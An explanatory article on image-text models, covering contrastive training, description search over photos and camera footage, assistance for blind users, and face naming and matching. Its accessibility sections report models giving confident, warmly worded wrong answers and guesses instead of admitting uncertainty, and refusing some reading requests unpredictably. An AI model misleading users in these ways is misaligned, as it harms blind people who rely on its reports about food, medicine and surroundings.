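# Dual-use risks of image-text models: surveillance, harmful image retrieval and accessibility

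## How do models link pictures and words, and why can one model serve such different ends?

An image-text model learns from pictures and language together. There are two main designs. A matching model, such as CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, scores how well a picture fits a piece of text. A vision-language model takes pictures as input and answers in text, as chat assistants do when someone uploads a photo. Blind people use these models to find out what is in front of them, and families and archivists use them to search picture collections. The same models can help police, stalkers and people who look for abusive images.

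Immich and Frigate, two programs for home use, apply the same kind of search to different ends. Immich is a photo library that people run on their own computer. According to *Searching*, a page of its documentation, the owner can find pictures by typing a description, even if nobody ever labelled them. A search for "child with a yellow bucket on a beach" could turn up a lost holiday photograph. Frigate is a recorder for security cameras. As its *Semantic Search* page explains, it keeps a thumbnail of each object it tracks, such as a person or a car, and ranks the thumbnails against whatever the owner types. A search for "man in a red jacket" might find a burglar or a neighbour walking home. The two programs can run different matching models, but both turn the words into a list of numbers, compare it with the lists stored for the pictures, and put the closest first.

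### Training on pairs

Such a list of numbers is called an embedding. Good embeddings place similar things close together, so a picture of a dog lies near the words "a dog on a lawn". Models learn to do this through contrastive training, which teaches them to tell matching pairs of images and text from mismatched ones.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, collected 400 million pictures from the internet together with the text that accompanied each. They first tried to train a model to write the caption. That went slowly, because people put all sorts of text beside a picture and the exact words are hard to predict. So they switched to an easier task: given a pile of pictures and a pile of texts, work out which text belongs to which picture. One round of training goes like this:

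1. Take a batch of N pictures with their N texts. For CLIP, N was 32,768.
2. An image encoder (a neural network) turns each picture into an embedding, and a text encoder turns each text into an embedding of the same length.
3. Compute the similarity of every picture to every text. This gives a table of N × N scores, in which N entries belong to true pairs and N² − N to mismatches. CLIP's batches held more than a billion mismatches each.
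4. Compute the loss, a single number that is low when the true pairs outscore the mismatches. Adjust both encoders slightly so as to lower it, and take the next batch.

The score in step 3 is the cosine similarity. For picture i with embedding $v_i$ and text j with embedding $w_j$ it is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert \, \lVert w_j\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the length of each embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), so that only direction counts. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, −1 the opposite direction. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) sets out CLIP's loss in two halves, which combine into

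$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{S_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

Here $S_{ii}$ is the score of a true pair. The left-hand fraction compares it with the scores of the same picture against all N texts, and can be read as the probability that the model assigns to the right text. The right-hand fraction does the same for one text against all N pictures. The temperature τ is a small positive number that stretches the differences between scores; CLIP started it at 0.07 and adjusted it during training. Suppose a picture scores 0.3 with its own text and 0.1 with each of two others. At τ = 0.07, the right text gets a probability of 0.90. At τ = 1, it gets 0.38, only slightly above the 0.33 of a random guess.

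The loss treats every other text in the batch as wrong, which is not quite right when a batch holds thousands of pictures and several show dogs. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) call this assumption "noisy and imperfect" in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, but it does little damage in practice. Their variant, SigLIP, classifies each picture-text pair separately as matching or not, so it needs no sums over the whole batch. Training also took fewer computing resources. One SigLIP model trained for five days on 32 of Google's AI chips, whereas Zhai and colleagues put CLIP at roughly ten days on 256 cores of an older generation.

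### A worked ranking

Suppose a household keeps its family photographs and its camera stills on one disk, and the image encoder has turned them into the embeddings below. The numbers are invented, and a real model uses far more of them for each embedding. The text encoder turns "children building a sandcastle" into (6, 2, 3) and "man in a red jacket at a gate" into (2, 6, 3).

| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to "children building a sandcastle" | Similarity to "man in a red jacket at a gate" |
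|---|---|---|---|
| A: children on a beach | (8, 1, 4) | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| B: man at the front gate | (1, 8, 4) | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| C: empty car park by the sea | (4, 1, 8) | 0.79 | 0.60 |

For picture A and the sandcastle, the top line of the formula is 6×8 + 2×1 + 3×4 = 62. The text embedding has length 7 and the picture embedding length 9, so the similarity is 62/63, or 0.98. The pictures rank A, C, B for the first query and B, C, A for the second.

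Both searches used the same model and the same stored embeddings. Only the text query changed, so the same system can find family photos or track a man's visits to the house.

### Sorting pictures and searching them

A matching model can also sort pictures into categories it has seen no labelled examples of. This is called zero-shot classification, and it reverses the ranking step by comparing one picture with several texts. The user writes a sentence for each category ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog"), the model embeds the sentences and the picture, and it chooses the category whose sentence is most similar to the picture. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues classified 76.2% of pictures correctly this way. This equalled the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled pictures.

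CLIP's accuracy depends a good deal on how the label is worded. Writing "a photo of a" before the label raised its ImageNet score by 1.3 percentage points, probably because captions on the internet are seldom a single word. Averaging over 80 such phrasings added another 3.5 points. A label on its own can also be ambiguous, since "crane" could mean a bird or a machine. On some tasks no phrasing helped much, and the model was poor at counting objects and telling aircraft variants apart.

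Zero-shot classification always returns a label from the list it is given, even when none fits. Radford and colleagues ran 10,000 photographs of faces through CLIP with a list of race and gender labels, to which they had added crime-related and animal labels. CLIP assigned a crime-related or animal label to 35.0% of the children aged three to nine, but to only 4.3% after the researchers added the label "child". Whoever writes the list therefore determines much of the result, and may not realize it.

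Searching a collection, or retrieval, depends on an index. The program embeds each picture once, when it arrives, and stores the result. A later search only has to embed the query and compare it with the stored results, which takes very little computing. In Immich's published timings for dozens of matching models on an ordinary desktop processor, a small version of the original CLIP needs about two thousandths of a second per pass. Immich also lists recall, the share of searches that bring the right picture into the first one, five or ten results, averaged over those three cut-offs. In English, OpenAI's 2021 models reach 69 to 73%, and the best versions of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, reach about 86%.

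Anyone who holds an image index can also keep searching it after its original purpose has ended, including for things that nobody had in mind when the pictures were taken.

A ranking has a top result even when nothing in the collection fits the query, which limits what it can be used to automate. Frigate does not let owners set an alert that compares typed words with thumbnails, because the scores of right and wrong matches are often too close for a clear cut-off. The loss gives some reason to expect this problem. Adding the same amount to every score in the table leaves L unchanged, so training determines which score should be higher but not how high a good score is. As a workaround, Frigate recommends finding three to five good thumbnails by text search and then setting an alert for pictures that resemble them. For text searches in *Explore*, it advises phrasing a query like a picture caption,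 such as "red sedan driving down a residential street on a sunny day" instead of "red car". CLIP also worked better with caption-like phrases than with single words.

*What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) lists fine detail, long descriptions and composition (how the parts of a scene relate to each other) as known weaknesses of matching models of this type. Developers have therefore begun to make embeddings with a whole vision-language model. For *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a team at Alibaba took such models, removed the part that produces words, and used the internal state at the end of the input as the embedding. In the two versions for pictures, video and text, the embedding is a list of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers. Training is still contrastive, and ranking still uses cosine similarity.

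### From matching to answering

A vision-language model has to feed a picture into a language model, which works on tokens (pieces of text, each represented inside the model as a list of numbers). *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a very simple way to do this. Its model, LLaVA, connects CLIP's image encoder to an existing language model with a single matrix, W. The encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, Z, and the matrix converts them into H = W·Z, a series of lists that are each the same length as a token's list. The language model then processes H alongside the user's question as though the picture were extra words.

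Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 captioned pictures to train only the projection matrix W, keeping the encoder and the language model fixed. In the second, they trained W and the language model on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated those examples from captions and the coordinates of objects in the pictures, without access to the pictures themselves.

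Later models keep this design. Gemma 3, a Google model with open weights (anyone can download, run and retrain it), splits a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to give the language model 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a bigger system with the same three parts: an image encoder that began as SigLIP 2, a small connecting network, and a language model of up to 235 billion parameters. Many chat models thus still use matching models such as SigLIP 2 to process images. When *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared image encoders in this role, versions of SigLIP 2 filled the top places.

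A matching model can only compare a picture with words that somebody supplies, so the user must already have a guess about what the picture shows. A vision-language model produces the words itself, so the user can ask about the picture without one.

### Dual use, and four abilities that people confuse

A technology is dual-use when the same ability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Radford and colleagues preferred "omni-use" and gave the example of reading text in pictures, which makes scanned documents searchable, drives screen readers for blind people, and reads licence plates. They also noted that a user can give CLIP pictures of cats and dogs and ask for the cats, or give it pictures from a department store and ask for the shoplifters. CLIP does the same computation in both cases, but its similarity score doesn't establish whether a picture can show that someone is a shoplifter.

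Arguments about image-text models and privacy often run together four abilities that work in different ways:

- Naming a person means going from a picture to a name. The model must have met that face with that name in its training data, or find the name in the picture itself, on a badge or in a caption. CLIP could do this for some celebrities, though no one had trained it to.
- Matching two faces is face recognition proper. A program measures a face and compares the result with stored measurements, either to confirm one identity (verification) or to search through many (identification). It yields a name only if somebody has stored one with the face.
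- Description search finds people by what they wear, carry or do. It needs neither a name nor a stored face.
- Inferring facts means working out something that the picture does not state, such as where someone took it (geolocation).

Immich and Frigate both treat face recognition and free-text search as separate functions with separate settings. The distinction matters for any rule about these systems. An assistant that refuses to name strangers may still work out which street they are standing in, and a ban on face recognition, read narrowly, would still let someone search footage for a man in a red jacket. The two functions can also be used together. A text search can pick one person out of a week of footage, and a face-recognition program can then try to identify them.

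### What was new in 2021

Radford and colleagues trace research on searching for pictures with words back to the 1990s. But before CLIP, a developer who wanted a new category usually had to collect labelled examples of it and train a model on them, which took money and some expertise. The earlier attempt at zero-shot classification that Radford and colleagues compared with CLIP, from 2017, reached 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP reached 76.2%, which made the method useful, and OpenAI published the model's weights along with the paper.

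Radford and colleagues expected CLIP to have the largest effect on niche kinds of surveillance for which nobody had built a model, because it needed no training data for the task and "could lower the skill requirements". They expected less effect on face recognition, where large datasets and better specialised models already existed. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) likewise argued in *Evaluating CLIP* that people with no expertise in AI could use the model, and warned that this could lower the barrier to questionable uses. CLIP's results on camera footage were mixed, so in 2021 these warnings were largely predictions.

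The forecast about skill, at least, has held up. In the program Frigate, the owner can now search camera footage by description after switching on a setting. This requires a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and a graphics card is optional. Once Frigate has downloaded the model, the search works without an internet connection, so users can search footage without going through a developer or company.

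## What do blind people and people searching for pictures gain?

Blind people use vision-language models mainly for small tasks that a sighted person does at a glance. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people a phone app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. They used it 551 times in two weeks, about two thirds of the time in a home. The most common purpose was to identify something, such as the variety of an apple or a wine (21% of uses, adjusted so that frequent users don't dominate). Reading came next, at 14%, with material ranging from food packets to prescriptions and tax documents. Participants also asked whether pomegranates looked ripe, whether their clothes matched, and whether dropped headphones were in the camera's view. A Paralympic athlete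 checked that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill. An artist asked how his clay sculptures would look to sighted people.

Blind people also use vision-language models to understand what is on their screens. They usually work with a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on the screen. For pictures, it relies on alt text, a description written by the page's creator, but many pictures have none. A vision-language model can still describe these pictures. Eight of the 20 participants also pointed the app at their computer screen when the screen reader failed. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026), based on a survey of 1,070 AI users with disabilities and 665 without, suggests that AI may be especially helpful for turning information from one form into another.

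Friends, relatives and paid interpreters could already provide some of this help, but asking a person has drawbacks. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used AI to describe pictures. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% would mostly or always use only AI, often because they found it embarrassing to discuss private matters with someone. When safety mattered most, 54% leaned towards human help. Respondents also leaned towards human help when they worried about where their data would end up, since an AI service may store the photo.

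### From volunteers to an AI assistant

Hans Jørgen Wiberg, a visually impaired Danish craftsman, had the idea for Be My Eyes, an app in which a blind person makes a video call and a sighted volunteer describes what the phone's camera shows. It launched in January 2015, and 10,000 volunteers signed up within a day, according to the company's *Making the world more accessible*. By March 2023 it had 6.3 million volunteers, but callers still sometimes waited several minutes, as Truly reported in *How GPT-4 is helping the blind to see* (2023).

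That month Be My Eyes introduced Be My AI, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, at first only for testers. The user sends a photo instead of calling someone. OpenAI's promotional account of the project, *Be My Eyes*, gives the example of a photo of the inside of a fridge. The assistant names the contents, works out what the user could cook with them, and supplies a recipe on request. Earlier recognition apps could name objects but couldn't hold a conversation about them.

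Sign-ups have grown faster since then. The number of blind and low-vision users rose from 250,000 in October 2020 to 500,000 in May 2023, or about 8,000 a month. In March 2026 Be My Eyes (2026) announced that it had passed one million, along with ten million volunteers. It had therefore gained nearly 15,000 users a month since May 2023, and in the Double Tap interview *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*, the chief executive, Mike Buckley, put the current figure at around 16,000. These totals include everyone who has ever signed up, even people who only want to talk to volunteers, so fewer people use the AI assistant. A million is only about 0.3% of the 340 million people who the company estimates are blind or have low vision.

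The assistant has not replaced the volunteers. In a survey by Garg and colleagues, half of the respondents still used remote human help to identify products at least weekly, while 77% used AI that often.

Smart glasses with a built-in camera let the user take pictures without holding a phone, which helps someone with a cane in one hand. Be My Eyes began a partnership with Meta in September 2024. By March 2025, 29% of Garg and colleagues' respondents were using Ray-Ban Meta glasses to identify products. In April 2026, Be My Eyes made its Groups feature available hands-free on Meta's glasses (Be My Eyes newsletter, 2026). Two organisations for blind people gave 20 pairs to veterans with vision loss in Detroit (Lindblom, *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit*, 2026). In Pittsburgh, 87-year-old Charlie Haley was eager to know whether he would be able to read with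 his pair (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pittsburgh veterans with visual impairments offered a measure of independence*, 2026).

### From photograph to follow-up question

One participant in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted to know whether a piece of cheese was still fresh. The researchers had modelled their app on Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind people, and it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. His request would have gone like this:

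1. He photographs the cheese. The app sends the photo to GPT-4o with a fixed instruction to describe it in one sentence and leave out anything that would be obvious to a blind person.
2. The description comes back as text, which his phone can read aloud.
3. He asks, "Is there any blue mold on the cheese?" The app sends the photo again, together with the conversation so far, so that the model processes the same picture with a specific question.
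4. The model answers that there is no visible blue mould.

A friend who was with him looked at the cheese and saw mould.

Participants asked at least one such question in 68% of their uses. Be My AI works in much the same way, but it did not accept a question with the first photo when Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Say It My Way*. In the lab, they taught 11 blind people some ways to steer the assistant, then had them use it for ten days, which produced 418 interactions in all. Six of the 11 considered it a critical limitation that they had to sit through a long description before they could ask their question. Over the ten days, participants typically entered 10 words per interaction and got 160 back. Most interactions were short, but one woman needed ten rounds to find ranch dressing in her fridge.

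### How often the answers are right

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues compared the app's replies with the photographs and found no false details in 91.8% of the first descriptions. In the team's earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of 316 descriptions got full marks for accuracy. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the newer scoring counted only false details, but users were also more satisfied. Their average rating was 4.1 out of 5, up from 2.8 in the earlier study.

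The app did much worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 549 that could be answered from their photos. The app answered 56.6% of them correctly and 6.4% correctly but incompletely. For 22.2%, its answer contained something false. It declined to answer 10.8%, and most of the rest failed for technical reasons.

The app correctly answered 77% of questions about colour and other visible features, the highest share for any type of request, and 58% of requests to identify objects. Reading text was the most common request, and 35% of those answers contained false information. Many of these errors were small and plausible, such as the wrong cooking time, or a medicine dose of 200 milligrams instead of 100. The app also refused text requests unpredictably. It read one participant a letter with details of his salary, but refused to read similar mail to another.

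The same model probably does so well on descriptions and so badly on questions partly because the tasks differ. A one-sentence description can leave out whatever is hard to see, but a question about the cooking time depends on one small line of print. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also suspect that training chat models on human ratings contributes to the problem. People tend to rate a helpful-sounding answer above an admission of uncertainty, so the training may reward plausible guesses.

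Users of Be My AI reported better results. In the diary part of Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, 286 of 363 interactions (79%) were short exchanges that the user considered successful. Because users judged success themselves, an exchange with an unnoticed error would count as a success. This may explain some of the gap between the two studies, which also differed in the app and in what they counted. When an exchange failed, the needed information was often missing from the photo or unreadable in it, and sending more photos solved 66% of those cases. The model could not handle some other requests, such as working out the dimensions of a sofa for a new cover.

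### Photographs taken without seeing the subject

Anders Søgaard and colleagues reviewed the usual tests for vision models and found that they mostly use clear, well-composed pictures taken by sighted people, according to sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*. Photos taken by blind people are often blurred or crooked, or cut off the thing that matters.

*Shifted Reality* (Agarwal and Mowar, 2024) was an early test of what happens then. The researchers took photos from VizWiz, a collection of pictures and questions from blind people, and rotated, darkened, blurred or cropped them. In one case they cropped the calorie count off a photo of a juice bottle and asked GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, how many calories the drink contained. It correctly answered 50 per serving, presumably from what it had learned about the product. A blind user could not tell that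 the number wasn't in the photo, and the answer would be wrong if the manufacturer had changed the calorie content. The researchers found no harm from blurring, but they used only 8 to 16 pictures for each kind of change, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

Blur was the most damaging fault in a larger set of real photos. For this second part of their study, Garg and colleagues selected 1,859 VizWiz photos of household products, leaving out those that most sighted people couldn't describe. They counted a caption as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right.

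| Model | No quality problem (729 photos) | At least one problem (1,130 photos) | Several problems (670 of the 1,130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The best model was wrong about one in 67 good photos and one in four poor photos. Llama and Molmo have open weights, so someone worried about privacy could run them without sending photos of letters or medicines to a company. But they made many more errors than the best model on poor photos, and models of this size need more computing power than most homes have.

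Two thirds of the survey respondents who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. Seeing AI beeps to guide the camera towards a product or its barcode, and Be My AI may suggest taking another picture, but respondents had mixed opinions of both. Several wanted guidance on lighting and framing while they were aiming the camera, and one complained that a warning about poor quality is little use to someone blind from birth unless it also explains how to fix the photo.

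### Noticing a wrong answer

Users do catch some errors. When Be My AI told a woman that her bag of salad had expired in February 2024, she knew it couldn't be that old. Garg and colleagues heard of an app that identified green beans as spark plugs, an error that is easy to notice when holding the can. Mistakes between similar things are harder to catch. One respondent's app identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is very allergic to peaches. Another respondent suspected a mistake about a medicine only because the prescription was taking too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy.

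In an experiment by Hong and Kacorri, which Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants used a prototype app to identify common foods and noticed only about half of its errors, even after several attempts. More than half of Garg and colleagues' own respondents rarely or never asked a sighted person to check a product description. More than 45% relied mostly or always on AI to read medication labels, although several of the apps warn against it. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues saw a few people accept wrong answers about microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which were hard to check by other means.

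Users' confidence in a model's answers can grow faster than the answers' accuracy. One participant in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gradually stopped checking answers after a run of good ones. The model's tone may add to the problem. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT's Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, a 2025 study with blind users, found that ChatGPT sometimes gave warm encouragement while guiding people the wrong way. When asked about a jar of oregano, it described typical ingredients instead of reading the label.

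Some participants wanted the assistant to admit when it was unsure, and to say "probably" when it was guessing. Another approach is to let people examine a picture in more than one way. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes earlier work on ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore the parts of an image by touch. They were more sceptical of AI errors when they used it than when they read a generated caption.

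People also disagree about what an assistant should do when the camera shows a person. This is a separate dispute because it involves more than accuracy.

### Right once and right every time

The models in these user studies date from 2025 or earlier. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google tested 18 more models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures and some without. One picture question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

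The questions came in groups of four close variants. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on repeated tries. Yet each model could get every group right if it had several tries. A person who asks only once, and can't see the answer for themselves, can't tell whether the model got it right that time.

Small error rates also add up over a day. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, someone who asks it 20 questions in a day has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

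In Kelly and colleagues' test, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses in current models. Neither result directly measures the error rate for blind users. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had answered wrong, which makes their test harder than everyday use. But a photo taken by someone who can't see the subject may be harder to interpret than a picture made for a test.

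### Searching a picture collection

People who search picture collections benefit mainly because nobody has to label the pictures first. Captioning a shoebox of scanned family photos takes an evening or two, and a large archive could take years.

Newer models also find the right picture more reliably. The best SigLIP 2 models miss it about half as often as OpenAI's models from 2021, according to Immich's recall figures. These figures come from test collections with known right answers and don't measure how much time a family saves.

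Matching models also suit some searches better than others. Someone looking for one lost holiday photo needs it to appear near the top of the results, which is what Immich's figure measures. A historian who wants every photograph of a flood, a biologist counting sightings of a rare bird, or a service that searches for abusive images to remove them needs to know how many relevant pictures the search missed, and a good first page of results doesn't show that.

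Mistakes do little harm when a sighted person searches family photos, because they can look over ten thumbnails in a few seconds, ignore the wrong ones and rephrase the query if the photo isn't there. A blind person who asks what is in a can gets one answer, and often has to open the can to check it.

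## Can these models name a person in a photograph?

A computer can get from a face to a name in three ways. An image-text model may produce the name because its training data included captioned pictures of that person. A face-recognition program can compare the face with a stored set of named faces. Or an assistant can send the picture to an outside face search engine and take the name from the web pages it returns. The first method works mainly for famous people, the second works only for people in the stored set, and the third can work for anyone whose picture is on a page the search engine has indexed.

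### Names recalled from training

In an early test of recall, Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of celebrities and a list of names to choose from. The best version chose the right name for 59.2% of the pictures when the list had 100 names, and for 43.3% when it had 1,000. Random guessing would have scored 1% and 0.1%. Nobody had trained CLIP to recognise faces, so it must have picked up the names from captions on the internet. Radford and colleagues said it still could not compete with products such as Google's celebrity recognition.

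They also predicted that as models became more powerful, they would need fewer pictures of a person to connect the face with the name. This matters because most people have only a handful of captioned pictures online. A model that needs ten pictures instead of thousands might name not only film stars but also a local councillor, or anyone with a photo on their employer's website.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, designed a test that bears on this. Its purpose is to find out whether pictures of a particular person were in a model's training data, using only the model's answers:

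1. Collect some photographs of the person (up to 30 in the experiments) and make a list of 1,000 names that includes the real one.
2. Put each name into a sentence such as "a photo of" followed by the name. Hintersdorf and colleagues used 21 different sentences.
3. For each sentence, let the model choose the best-fitting name for every photograph. The name it chooses most often is the result for that sentence.
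4. If the real name wins for at least one of the 21 sentences, conclude that the person was in the training data.

A model whose training data did not include the person would have about a one in 1,000 chance of choosing the right name for a single photo, and a far smaller chance of choosing it repeatedly.

To check the method against known answers, Hintersdorf and colleagues added pictures of 100 actors, with their names, to a collection of 2.8 million captioned images and kept another 100 actors out. They then trained 18 models, varying the number of pictures of each actor. With 75 pictures per person, the test detected more than 95% of the actors who had been added and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others. With ten pictures, it detected about two thirds of the added actors. With a single picture, it still detected about a quarter of them in one of the models.

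Hintersdorf and colleagues ran the same test on CLIP-style models that other researchers had trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Among people who appeared fewer than 300 times in the training data, the test correctly identified at least 69% as present. Even for people with only 25 to 50 pictures, it identified about three in five when run on the largest model. The test produced no false alarms on these models, but that is weak evidence because they had found only eight suitable people who were missing from the data.

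The method can help someone who suspects that a company trained a model on their photos without permission. Whoever runs it must already have the person's name, so it doesn't identify strangers. But it shows that a model can link a name to a face after very few examples, and that someone with a list of candidate names could recover the right one.

### Did the prediction come true?

The results partly support Radford and colleagues' expectation that larger models would identify more people. Larger models did so when trained on the 400 million pairs, but size made no visible difference on the smaller collection. A proper test would compare several generations of models on people with the same number of training pictures, and none of these experiments did that.

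Some later models are surprisingly bad at naming celebrities. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports a pilot test of InternVL3.5, a family of vision-language models with open weights. The version with 14 billion parameters named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly in all four pictures of each. It recognized Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four pictures and Lionel Messi in none, twice mistaking Messi for Ronaldo. InternVL3.5 had to produce the name unaided, which is harder than choosing from a list, as CLIP did. Even so, a more capable model doesn't always recall more names. Training data probably matters at least as much as capability, and so does later tuning, since developers train many assistants to refuse to name people.

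Other models from 2026 do recall names from faces. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of edited famous pictures, includes named people only if the open-weight model Kimi-K3 could identify their portraits without the surrounding scene. The scene alone can also be enough for a model to name someone. In 132 well-known photographs, the researchers replaced a public figure's face with an artificial one and asked models who was in the picture. Kimi-K3 still named the original person in 62.1% of its answers, and the highest rate for any model was 72.7%. One model answered that the new face was not John F. Kennedy's when given the face alone, but named Kennedy when given the whole photograph.

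A correct name doesn't prove that a model recognised the face, because the model may have recalled a well-known picture. For the same reason, hiding a famous person's face doesn't always conceal their identity. A private person photographed at a bus stop is safer from this kind of recall, because no well-known picture of the scene exists.

A model that never names the person in a photo may still base its answers to other questions on a guess about who it is. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate people's ages. Given a photo of the actor Will Smith at 32, Google's Gemma 3 answered 50, close to his age when the model's training data ended. It gave the same answer when the photo was covered in heavy noise. The model had apparently identified him and recalled his age. Gemma 3 also made some very large errors on people who weren't famous,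 and the researchers suspect that it had mistaken them for someone else.

### Comparing one face with another

Dedicated face recognition works whether or not a person is famous. A network trained on labelled faces turns each face into an embedding, and the program treats two faces as a match if the similarity between their embeddings exceeds a threshold. For *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), a study of politicians' pictures on Instagram, one of the researchers collected about 15 known pictures of each leading candidate by hand, and the program compared every face in the posts with these.

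A vision-language model can also compare faces itself, if someone gives it two pictures and asks whether they show the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open models this way on several standard collections of faces. The models gave yes-or-no answers for 6,000 pairs from each collection, half of them showing the same person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of faces from the web, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B did best, with 93.28% of its answers correct. A dedicated face-recognition program got 99.83%. Thirteen of the models scored below 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

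The gap widened on harder pairs. When the two pictures were taken 30 years apart, Qwen2-VL-7B fell to 66%, while the dedicated program fell only to 98%. Larger models did not always do better. In Qwen's next generation, the 32-billion-parameter version scored ten points lower on LFW than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Extra training on faces helped a little. *FaceLLM* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) describes a model of the same name, a version of InternVL3 tuned on 87,632 questions and answers about face pictures. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which covered things like face shape, skin and expression but not who the person was. The tuning raised accuracy on LFW from 87.9% to 90.7%.

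By August 2026 a general model had come much closer to dedicated programs. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) had four open models score 200,000 pairs of photographs from LFW, from 0 to 1, for how likely they were to show the same person. The best model, Gemma 4, had an equal error rate of 1.3%. This common summary of accuracy is the error rate at the score threshold where the false match rate (the share of different-person pairs accepted) equals the miss rate (the share of same-person pairs rejected). Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the miss rate.

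Gemma 4 did worse at the strict settings that a search needs. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it missed 6.9% of the true pairs, compared with about 6% for AdaFace, a dedicated program. At 0.01%, Gemma 4 missed 21.4%, while AdaFace still missed about 6%. One likely reason is that the general models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, so many pairs tie at the same score and no threshold can separate them.

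Even this comparison probably overstates how well Gemma 4 performs relative to the dedicated programs. Gemma 4 was given the whole picture, including hair and background, while the dedicated programs were given only a small crop of the face. Their miss rate of 6% hardly changed with the threshold, which suggests that some of the crops were badly prepared, especially since a dedicated program made almost no errors on LFW in the 2025 benchmark. Gemma 4 may also have been trained on LFW, which is public.

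General models have more trouble with pictures from unusual cameras. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026) had models match ordinary photographs with infrared and thermal pictures, which can be taken in the dark. A small program built for this task beat every general model they tested.

All four face-matching benchmarks in this section, including the fourth, which measures fairness, used open models. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because the face datasets' licences did not allow testing them. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 may do better.

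### Errors by ethnicity and gender

Error rates also differ between groups of people, but not always in the same direction. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two face collections, IJB-C and Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). They left one model out of the analysis because it gave only two different scores. FaceLLM was the most accurate of the remaining eight on both collections, with these equal error rates:

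| Group | IJB-C | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| African | 4.7% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 4.3% | 21.2% |
| South Asian | 4.0% | 29.1% |
| White | 5.5% | 27.9% |
| All | 5.1% | 29.5% |

On IJB-C, five of the eight models had their highest error rate on white people, whereas dedicated face-recognition programs have more often done worst on people with darker skin. On RFW, all eight models had their highest error rate on African faces.

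The RFW result is stronger evidence because RFW has 6,000 pairs for each group. The IJB-C sample had only 670 comparisons between African faces, so a one-point difference in that sample could easily be chance. Error rates differ so much between the two collections because IJB-C has more pictures of each person, about 20 on average, and Öztürk and colleagues averaged the scores over all of them. Someone trying to identify a stranger from one photo would do worse than the results on either collection suggest.

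Gender made less difference. FaceLLM had an equal error rate of 5.4% for women and 4.8% for men on IJB-C, and the largest gap for any model was 3.8 percentage points. RFW has no gender labels.

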